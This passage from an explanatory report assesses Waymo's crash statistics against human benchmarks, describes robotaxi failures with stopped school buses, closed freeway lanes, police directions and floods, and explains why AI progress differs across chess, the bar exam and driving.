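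The 95% reduction is based on three serious crashes involving Waymo cars. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.82%. The expected number was therefore about 58 (55 / 0.9482), which leaves three that happened. The rates by city suggest that two were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

Chance could easily have made the count of three serious crashes somewhat higher or lower. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is 0.62 to 8.77. The human benchmark is 58 crashes, so the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Waymo's cars almost certainly have far fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, but the 95% figure is much less precise than it looks. An older edition of Waymo's page gave a reduction of 92%, or 35 fewer crashes, which also implies three crashes.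 The percentage has risen since then because the cars drove further without another confirmed serious crash.

Waymo counts a serious crash as confirmed only if a police report records a serious injury or a death. It marks a case "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the report in time. If three of those unknown cases turned out to be serious, the figure would fall to 90%.

Waymo's researchers had already applied the same method to 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They found statistically significant reductions in injury, airbag and serious crashes compared with human drivers. Of the 11 crash types they examined, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction, at 96% (interval 87% to 99%), and no type was significantly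 more common than among human drivers.

Waymo's newer data have the same pattern. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction in rear-end crashes was much smaller, with 88 instead of 169. A car that never follows too closely can still do little about the driver behind it, which helps to explain the smaller reduction. Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than people did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often, and the 40% difference could be due to chance.

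### What the mileage can show about deaths

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to establish their fatality rate. People in the US were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car's true rate is F deaths per mile, the chance that it drives N miles without a death is about e^(−F·N). For a fleet with no deaths to demonstrate with 95% confidence that its rate is below the human one, that chance has to fall to 5% at the human rate:

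N = ln(20) / F = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12½ years to cover about 275 million miles. Estimating a fatality rate to within 20% would take the same cars 400 years. The relative margin of error on a count of n deaths is about 1.96/√n, so the estimate requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' fatality rate.

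Waymo had driven almost the full 275 million miles by June 2026, but the calculation assumes no deaths, and there has been at least one. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The national rate is also the wrong one for city streets. In Teoh and colleagues' data, people had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This rate is higher than the national one partly because it counts each vehicle in a fatal crash. At this rate, people would have about six fatal crash involvements in 271 million miles.

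Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but they are included in its "serious injury or worse" category. That means there were at most three, unless one is among the cases still waiting for a police report. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, and six fatal crashes were therefore the average to expect, these would be the chances of so few:

| Waymo's fatal crashes | Chance of that many or fewer |
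|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

One fatal crash would be fairly good evidence that the cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers, but two or three wouldn't settle the question. Six is probably also too high, because human drivers' crashes in these areas happen on faster roads than Waymo's do. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test fatal crashes separately. It drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace would need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion.

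Indirect evidence suggests that driverless cars could prevent deaths. Speeding, alcohol and distraction are among the main causes of fatal crashes, and the software is designed to keep to the speed limit and can't be impaired by alcohol. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulation, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo's simulation of its own product is weaker evidence than a crash record, but it suggests that the reduction in serious crashes probably extends to fatal ones.

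### Empty cars, slow streets and drunk drivers

Driverless taxis often travel empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury in a crash. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Jang compared the more severe crashes of driverless cars from all US operators with those of human-driven cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference in injury rates.

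That is a large share of the difference in how often a crash injures someone, but Waymo's cars also crash less often. Multiplying Waymo's injury crashes by 44/28, as if every car had carried a passenger, would shrink the reduction from 82% to about 72%. This is only an approximation, because occupied cars may drive different routes at different times. Crashes with an airbag deployment provide another check, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in those crashes is also 82%.

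The type of street is a harder problem, because crashes tend to be less severe on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on such roads, compared with 8% of people's (the limit was unknown for another 24%). Quartz (2026) reports a related objection from analysts, that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. This limits where the results apply, but it doesn't make the cars look safer than they are on those roads.

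Waymo addresses this by weighting the human crash rate by location, so that districts where its cars drive more count for more. This makes a large difference in San Francisco. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark there is 4.6 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS rate is 1.3. The IIHS area for San Francisco includes Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city itself, where the streets are slower but more crowded. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two rates are almost the same.

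Waymo's benchmark is probably closer to the driving its cars do. But using the IIHS rate for San Francisco instead, corrected for unreported crashes, would lower the estimated reduction in injury crashes from 90% to 64% there and from 82% to about 71% overall. San Francisco also accounts for more than half of the 58 expected serious crashes, so the result for serious crashes depends heavily on which benchmark is used there. Neither source adjusts for time of day, which may make Waymo's cars look less safe than they are, since 41% of their crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

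Waymo publishes its own safety figures, but outsiders can check much of its work because the crash reports go to a federal agency and the company releases its mileage and list of crashes. IIHS used a different filter and human baseline, and found 81% fewer injury crashes, but it too relied on Waymo for mileage and crash descriptions. Those descriptions can mislead. Jang used a language model to determine from them which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only seven.

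Insurance claims are a useful check because people outside the company file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the reinsurance company Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. The paper reports reductions of 88% in property damage claims and 92% in injury claims. Because Waymo took part, the study's data are more independent than its authorship.

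The remaining objection is that the human average includes drunk and tired drivers. Comparing Waymo only with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment, barely changes the reductions in claims, which are then 86% and 90%. Removing the worst drivers would probably not close the gap either. If they accounted for a third of crashes and hardly any of the miles, excluding them would lower the IIHS human rate from 4.06 to about 2.7, still about twice Waymo's 1.28. They would have to account for more than two-thirds of crashes for their removal to bring the human rate down to Waymo's.

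Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver on the same city streets, but it is unknown whether they crash less often than a careful driver. Nobody records how many miles people drive while sober, rested and attentive, so researchers can't calculate a crash rate for people who always drive that way.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

In the US, companies have to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS said in July 2026 that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Crash counts without mileage are of little use for comparing driverless cars with people. For example, IIHS judged that ten crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, were serious enough for a person to report. That would match the human average if the cars had driven about 2.5 million miles, but their crash rate could be anywhere from twice the human average to half of it if they had driven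 between about 1.25 million and 5 million miles.

Waymo's results don't carry over to competitors such as Cruise, which General Motors owned. In an early comparison in San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. Cruise had driven only about 750,000 driverless miles at that point, so this is weak evidence about Cruise's long-run crash rate. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

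Comparing the mix of crash types doesn't require mileage data, and Jang found a similar pattern across companies. Automated cars rear-ended other vehicles only about 0.12 times as often as they were rear-ended. Excluding Waymo, the ratio was 0.14, although so few crashes remained that it could be as high as 0.45. The other companies' cars therefore also seem to rear-end people less often than people rear-end them, but they could still crash more often overall.

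Tesla does publish mileage for a different product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which needs a person in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when necessary. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) reports that Teslas using it go further between collisions than Teslas that people drive themselves, and further than the US average. Those results come from the person and the software together, so a crash that the driver prevents by grabbing the wheel doesn't count against the software. Tesla's figures are also worldwide averages for non-highway driving, and drivers may choose to switch the system on where driving is easy. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often a Tesla would crash with nobody at the wheel.

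The American crash reports are of little use for judging Chinese operators such as Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, which do most of their driving outside the US. A fair comparison would need their driverless miles in each city, a full list of their crashes, and local drivers' crash rate on the same streets, corrected for unreported crashes. A company's claim of millions of miles without a serious accident provides only the mileage.

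## What can human drivers do that driverless cars cannot?

An ordinary driver can drive on almost any road in most weather, and can usually work out what to do when a police officer or a row of cones overrides the normal rules. No driverless car can do all of that yet. Waymo's taxis crash less often than people do on the city streets they serve, but in 2025 and 2026 some passed stopped school buses and drove into closed freeway lanes. One pulled into an intersection after a police officer had signalled it to wait.

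### What Level 4 allows

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, according to what the system does and what it leaves to a person:

| Level | SAE's name | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | At most, warns or briefly intervenes | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest and watch the road |
| 2 | Partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road, ready to take over at any time |
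| 3 | Conditional automation | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Take over when the system requests it |
| 4 | High automation | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Full automation | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

Waymo's taxis are at Level 4. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is at Level 2 no matter how well it drives, because a person has to watch the road.

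The "certain conditions" in the table are the operational design domain, and the levels don't specify how large it has to be. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives as examples a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. A shuttle that runs along one street on dry days and a taxi that covers a whole city can both be Level 4. A higher level therefore doesn't mean greater skill, except at Level 5, which no vehicle has reached.

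### From sensors to steering

Many times a second, a driverless car detects and classifies the objects around it, predicts where each will go, and then plans a path and a speed. Waymo's cars use cameras, radar, microphones and lidar, which measures distances with laser light and builds a three-dimensional model of the surroundings. A Waymo manager gave an example in Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), in which the car identifies an object as a child, projects the child's path and steers around the child.

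When planning, a driverless car has to balance avoiding collisions, obeying the law, making progress and keeping out of other people's way. Several of the failures below happened in prediction or planning, after the sensors had picked up what mattered.

When a driverless car's software can't work out what is happening, the car can send a question to remote staff. The staff answer it or suggest what to do, but the software normally keeps driving. Human drivers have to manage without this help, and crash figures don't show how often driverless cars need it.

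### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses but then drove on too early. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

The software already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. A human driver knows that a bus letting children off isn't waiting for anyone to move.

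Waymo carried out the recall by updating the software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions. The August release probably wasn't the whole cause, though. According to the filing, engineers were investigating "increased rates" of such events, which implies that some had happened before. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) also reports six cases in Atlanta since May.

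The Austin school district counted 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) describes one in which the car drove past while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, but the company refused. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that by 1 December the district had recorded a 20th citation, after Waymo had finished its software update.

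Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, claimed in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that an update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked remote staff whether its signals were active. A human agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", so the car drove past. Federal investigators found that five other vehicles had also passed the bus during the same stop, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). If people were driving those five, as seems likely, human drivers often break this law, and doing better than them may be less impressive than it sounds.

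In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of the period, and a car is cited only if someone records the offence and pursues it.

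### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes the company's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". The cars soon had difficulty with roadworks, which supported his view. NHTSA's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes the first cases. The later ones come from *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong about the filings that followed.

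| Dates in 2026 | Cases | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving while it improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco | Left the freeways, recalled 3,871 cars, updated them and began to return on 25 June |
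| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed lanes | Narrowed the conditions for freeway driving |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered roadworks marked with cones | Added more limits, then left the freeways nationwide |

Waymo said that in the spring cases its software either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, said the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights while police chased it. Waymo gave him three free rides, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

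On 6 November a Waymo also tried to pass a *traffic break*, in which highway patrol cars hold back all traffic so that someone can clear debris from the road. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes how the car edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars, paused, and dropped back when the officers closed the gap. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first traffic break after moving to California confused him, but he saw police cars swerving ahead with their lights on, so he slowed down and stayed behind them. He argues that driving is partly a social activity, in which people read one another's intentions and improvise when no rule covers the situation.

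California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard" to public safety. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department noted that the new incidents had come after Waymo's earlier corrections, and it won't lift the ban until the company shows that its cars can handle roadworks and emergency vehicles. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars on 19 November and still had no permanent fix at the end of the month.

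Waymo says the 11 autumn cases caused no collisions or injuries. It describes its recalls as "standard steps" in refining the technology, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. However, the lack of injuries is weak evidence of safety, because 11 cases are few and the danger depends on whether workers are in the lane.

### An officer hidden from view

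A second recall on the same day concerned a collision in May 2026. At an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand, a Waymo recognised an officer's signal to stop and obeyed it. Passing cars then blocked its view of the officer. When the way ahead looked clear, it drove on without permission and hit a car that had been out of sight. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that its software didn't reliably retain an officer's instruction while the officer was out of view. A human driver would remember the instruction after losing sight of the officer.

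Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) appears to reproduce Waymo's original report of this crash in Austin. The Waymo was travelling at 8 miles per hour, both cars needed a tow, and no injuries were reported. The report mentions that police were directing traffic, but not that an officer had signalled the Waymo to stop, so anyone relying on it alone could easily miss the reason for the crash. Waymo also reported that the car was within its operational design domain, so the car failed at a task the company had approved it to do.

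Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo knows of no other collision with this cause. It is too early to call this update a success, given what happened after the first school bus and freeway fixes.

### Floods, maps and the edge of the service area

In April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The flood swept it off the road. Human drivers sometimes make the same mistake, and some drown.

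Waymo first responded by using weather controls and new map restrictions to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. In May it also paused service in Georgia and Texas. By October it said it had fixed the problem, and it opened its San Antonio service to all customers. Limiting where and when the cars drive is a sensible safety measure, but it does not make them better at judging a flood.

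A person can land in an unfamiliar city and drive a hire car out of the airport the same afternoon. Before Waymo opens in a new city, it maps the streets and tests its cars with specialists at the wheel. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that the company announced plans to do this in Germany.

Even so, the service areas are growing quickly. Waymo runs about 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. It provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In October 2026, it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Its northernmost service is in Denver.

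Tesla carries passengers without a driver only in Texas and Florida. It had more than 1,500 automated vehicles registered in Texas in November, up from 42 in May. Its San Antonio service area, one of its largest, covers 274 square miles, about a thousandth of the state. Tesla claims its driverless taxis have caused no injuries, though Texas Public Radio notes reports of several collisions. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's new Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

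The Chinese operators Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide also work within limited areas in certain cities. Pony.ai and Uber plan to put 2,000 driverless taxis on European roads, according to a headline in The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). None of the failures described above involved a Chinese company's cars, but that reflects where those companies operate and is little evidence of how well their cars drive.

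### How a safer driver can be a less able one

A crash rate is an average over all the miles a car drives, so it depends mostly on common situations. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 involves something odd, such as a closed lane or an officer directing traffic. People have 4 crashes per million ordinary miles and 40 per million odd ones. A driverless fleet has 1 and 1,000. The overall rates per million miles are then:

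people: 0.9999 × 4 + 0.0001 × 40 ≈ 4.0

driverless fleet: 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1

In this example, the driverless fleet crashes nearly three-quarters less often than human drivers overall, although it is 25 times as dangerous in unusual situations. The two rates for ordinary miles are close to what IIHS found for human drivers and Waymo, but the other numbers are invented. Nobody has published the real rates for unusual situations.

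Many of these failures don't appear in crash statistics. A Waymo that passes a stopped school bus can still detect a child and brake, so it may break the law many times without hitting anyone. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about 2 million miles a week in late 2025. Waymo's 12 citations came in about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would need a century to cover that distance. The per-mile rate makes the offence look very rare because most miles don't include a stopped school bus.

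Waymo also chooses which driving conditions enter its safety record. When it took its cars off the freeways, it kept the situations they handled worst out of its future record. Human crash statistics, by contrast, include people who set out in fog or took a wrong turn into roadworks.

Some driverless car crashes are poor evidence that humans drive better. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a student who had run out between parents' cars queuing near a school. The car was travelling at 17 miles per hour when it braked, and the student had minor injuries, according to Land Line. Many human drivers would have hit her too, although a careful one might have been driving more slowly beside the queue.

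The failures also come in clusters because the cars share software. Seven Waymos entered closed lanes near San Francisco on a single day. Human drivers make more varied mistakes, but nobody can correct thousands of drivers in under two weeks, as Waymo tried to do for its cars with the school bus update.

### Where "subhuman" still fits

Compared with an ordinary licence holder, today's driverless cars come out differently on each measure:

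| Measure | Is "subhuman" still right? |
|---|---|
| Injury crashes per mile on the city streets served | No for Waymo; unknown for other operators |
| Range of places, roads and weather | Yes, for every operator |
| Freeways with closed lanes | Yes for Waymo, which has withdrawn its driverless cars |
| Improvised directions from police | Probably, though the evidence is a few cases and one fix is recent |
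| Dealing with confusion without outside help | Yes, at least for Waymo |
| Stopping for school buses | Unknown |

The fifth row covers both cars that get stuck and cars that ask for advice. For example, Waymo's cars shut down during a power cut in San Francisco, where a human driver would have treated the dead traffic lights as stop signs and taken turns with other drivers.

Some licence holders never use freeways, and many refuse to drive in snow. A driverless taxi that covers most of a city may be more useful to them than their own licence. But most people who avoid freeways could still drive home on one if they had to.

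School buses are the hardest case to compare, because a useful comparison needs violations per bus encountered, for Waymo and for human drivers on the same streets. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall, but the filing doesn't give the rate.

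## Why does AI progress differ so much between tasks?

Chess has exact rules, allows unlimited practice and produces an undisputed result at the end of every game. City driving offers none of these in full, and it requires far more reliability than any exam. These differences explain much of why a machine beat the world chess champion in 1997 while driverless cars still drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026. The bar exam differs from both because a general-purpose model passed it without anyone programming legal rules into it.

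### What each task offers a learning system

| Property | Chess | Bar exam | City driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes, and complete | Written law, open to interpretation | Traffic law, which police and roadworks can override |
| Exact simulator | Yes | No | No, only approximations |
| Feedback | Clear, after every game | Instant for multiple choice, slow and disputed for essays | Clear for crashes, which are rare; vague otherwise |
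| Human data | Millions of games, though a program can do without them | Huge amounts of legal text and past questions | Plenty of ordinary traffic, little of anything odd |
| Rare situations | New positions all the time, but under the same rules | Few, since examiners keep to set subjects | Rare on any one mile, frequent across a fleet |
| Cost of an error | A lost game | A few marks | Possibly a death |
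| Need to act in real time | Mild: minutes or seconds per move | Mild: 1.8 minutes per multiple-choice question | Strict: often under a second |

Fixed rules let a program practise without people. The rules of chess fit into a short piece of code, and a move has exactly the same result in that code as on a real board, so AlphaZero could learn by playing itself. A driving simulator relies on assumptions about how a cyclist will react when a car edges forward. If those assumptions are wrong, the software learns to respond to behaviour that real cyclists don't show.

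For the bar exam, abundant text made up for the lack of a simulator. Statutes, judgments and textbooks contain the rules and many examples of lawyers applying them. Recordings of driving are less informative because they show what a driver did but seldom why.

Tasks also differ in how much time they allow. Chess engines and language models can often get a better answer by working for longer. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour covers about 18 metres every second, so it would travel about 180 metres during ten seconds of extra calculation. The car can stop instead, but it may then block a junction or an ambulance.

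### How often can a system be wrong?

A candidate can pass the bar exam with many wrong answers. GPT-4 missed about 49 of the 200 multiple-choice questions and still passed comfortably. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4.06 police-reported crash involvements per million miles, or one per 246,000 miles. That is about one every 20 years for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year.

Driving 246,000 miles at an average of 25 miles per hour takes about 9,800 hours, or 35 million seconds. If a driver makes one decision a second, only one decision in 35 million ends in a reported crash. Drivers make far more mistakes than that, but most do no harm. Even so, a system that was right 99.9% of the time would answer almost every bar exam question correctly but make a wrong driving decision about every 17 minutes.

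Rare situations make such reliability hard to reach. A fleet has to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering something that happens once in 10 million miles. Waymo's fleet would need nearly eight weeks to drive that far at its spring 2026 pace. In chess, a programmer can give a program more practice in a rare endgame by starting a thousand games from it.

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, saw the same problem in factories. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he reports that customers routinely rejected robots that worked flawlessly for a month and then got stuck in a corner, ran over someone's foot or fell down the stairs. They would tolerate one such failure in six months. Engineers got some robots to run for years without a fault by fixing the most frequent failure, then the next most frequent as it appeared, but this worked only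 on routes set out in advance. Waymo's limited service areas apply a similar idea to a whole city, where many more unexpected situations arise.

Average scores can also hide a weakness if the test has too few unusual cases. Granger, in *The encroachment of artificial intelligence*, recalls that researchers in the 1990s reported hit rates such as 91.4% for programs that read handwriting. Then websites began asking visitors to read distorted letters to prove they were human. People could do it easily, but the programs failed, and Granger says it took 14 years for someone to publish a reliable method for many of the popular versions.

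### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the idea that tasks people find hard tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec describes the shock of the early 1970s, when laboratories connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year college students, but the best programs for controlling robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1991, his university had two computers that played chess at grandmaster level when someone typed in the moves, but the best available robot for moving ordinary pieces was complex and unreliable.

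He concluded that "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting", and gave an evolutionary explanation. Animals have had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has shaped large parts of the brain for those tasks. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, people are bad at it but didn't notice until they could compare themselves with computers, and they underrate perception because everybody has it.

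By comparing the retina with computer-vision programs, Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take a billion calculations a second, and matching the whole brain ten trillion. He expected faster computers to close the gap, with robots that could clean bathrooms and cook meals arriving between about 2000 and 2010. In 2000 he raised his estimate for the brain to 100 trillion calculations a second. More computing power was evidently not enough. A single modern AI chip can do more than 100 trillion calculations a second, but robots still succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 AI Index figure in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*.

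The order in which AI managed the three tasks also departs partly from the paradox. Driving depends on evolutionarily old skills of seeing and moving, whereas chess and law involve abstract reasoning. Yet GPT-4's bar exam result came 26 years after Deep Blue's victory, and in between, in October 2020, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. Chess came first partly because brute-force search worked, and nobody had an equivalent search for legal questions. Moravec observes in Edge's *Ripples and Puddles* that enormous searches like Deep Blue's can sometimes stand in for human depth.

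The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the pattern exists. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested it and that it comes from the examples researchers choose to discuss. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs, but researchers rarely discuss these. They focus on tasks that people can do and machines can't, which make good research problems, and tasks that machines do better, which make useful products.

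This effect could be strong. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, 25 are easy for both people and machines, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for people and 25 are easy only for machines. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is then zero. But if researchers discuss all 50 tasks on which people and machines differ and only 10 of the others (five easy for both and five hard for both), the correlation among the tasks they discuss is −0.67.

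Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning may have evolved recently, but it may also depend so heavily on older parts of the brain that no one can build it separately. He points out that computer programs have reasoned well mainly in closed domains such as chess, and badly where they needed common sense. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) brought a breakthrough around 2012. The main ideas behind deep learning dated from the 1980s, but the paradox did not help predict that they would work.

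The effort a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes this point, describing the two kinds of difficulty as poorly aligned rather than opposite. The stronger claim, that the paradox can predict which task machines will master next, is hard to defend.

### Answers that a program can check

The way developers train models helps explain why progress differs between tasks. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For a maths problem, the model might write 16 solutions. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training reinforces the steps that led to correct answers. Developers call these automatic scores *verifiable rewards*. Because no human has to grade the answers, a company can train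 a model on huge numbers of problems.

The method depends on the model succeeding occasionally. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts will contain a correct solution only 15% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁶), and the other batches will have no correct solution to strengthen.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has collected expert opinion on this. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, draws on interviews, a literature review and a workshop to describe the limits of AI as of September 2025. AISI's summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, concludes that AI had reached expert level in some areas where answers are easy to check, such as maths and coding, and lagged elsewhere. Strategic decisions are hard to check because they may take years to play out, and even then it is hard to say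 which action caused the result. Other work depends on taste, and AISI suggests that winning an essay prize with human judges would be evidence of progress there.

These are informed opinions, largely from experts who think that scaling up language models could be enough to automate most intellectual work. Sceptics might have drawn up a different list. But if the explanation is right, models should improve faster on the parts of a job that a program can mark.

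The bar exam allows a rough test of the theory because it has both multiple-choice and essay questions. The leading models' multiple-choice results rose from GPT-4's 75.7% to around 90%, while law professors in Maryland found GPT-5.5 not noticeably better than o3 on essay exams. This fits the theory, though the two comparisons cover different models and years. But the theory can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4 already did much better on multiple choice than on essays in 2023, before the first reasoning models came out.

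Narayanan applies the same idea to legal argument. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won, but no model can write millions of legal arguments and get quick, accurate feedback on each. Driving falls between the two. A crash is easy to recognise, but nobody will let a car learn by crashing on public roads, and a mile without a crash is weak evidence that the car drove well.

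Developers can make some of this work easier to check by listing requirements, as Harvey did for legal tasks. But a list covers only what its writers thought of, so a document can meet nearly every requirement and still contain material errors.

### What developers choose to improve

Easy checking isn't enough to make AI good at a task. Many language models played chess poorly in 2025, even though an engine can score any move in a fraction of a second. Liu and colleagues' small model got much better at chess after training that included practice graded by Stockfish. The big AI companies could have done the same, but they probably had little reason to, because customers pay for working software and can get excellent chess for free.

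Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox describes what AI researchers consider worth working on. This fits the chess results and may help to explain the rapid progress in coding. But companies rarely publish what they train on, so when a model is good at something, anyone can say afterwards that its developers must have worked on it. The explanation makes a prediction only when someone knows the training data beforehand, as Liu and colleagues did.

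The tests that companies publish give some idea of their priorities. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) sorted the 37 benchmarks in the release documents for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 using a three-tier list of mental functions. The first tier contains functions that AI has largely mastered, such as understanding language. The second contains those with partial progress, such as planning, and the third contains those that AI researchers have rarely explored, such as empathy and lifelong learning. Nearly all the benchmarks tested only functions in the first two tiers.

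That finding is fairly weak evidence because the tiers depend on how much AI researchers have explored each function, so "rarely explored" functions would have few benchmarks almost by definition. A language model also sorted the functions into tiers, although the researchers repeated the sorting 50 times to check whether the results were stable.

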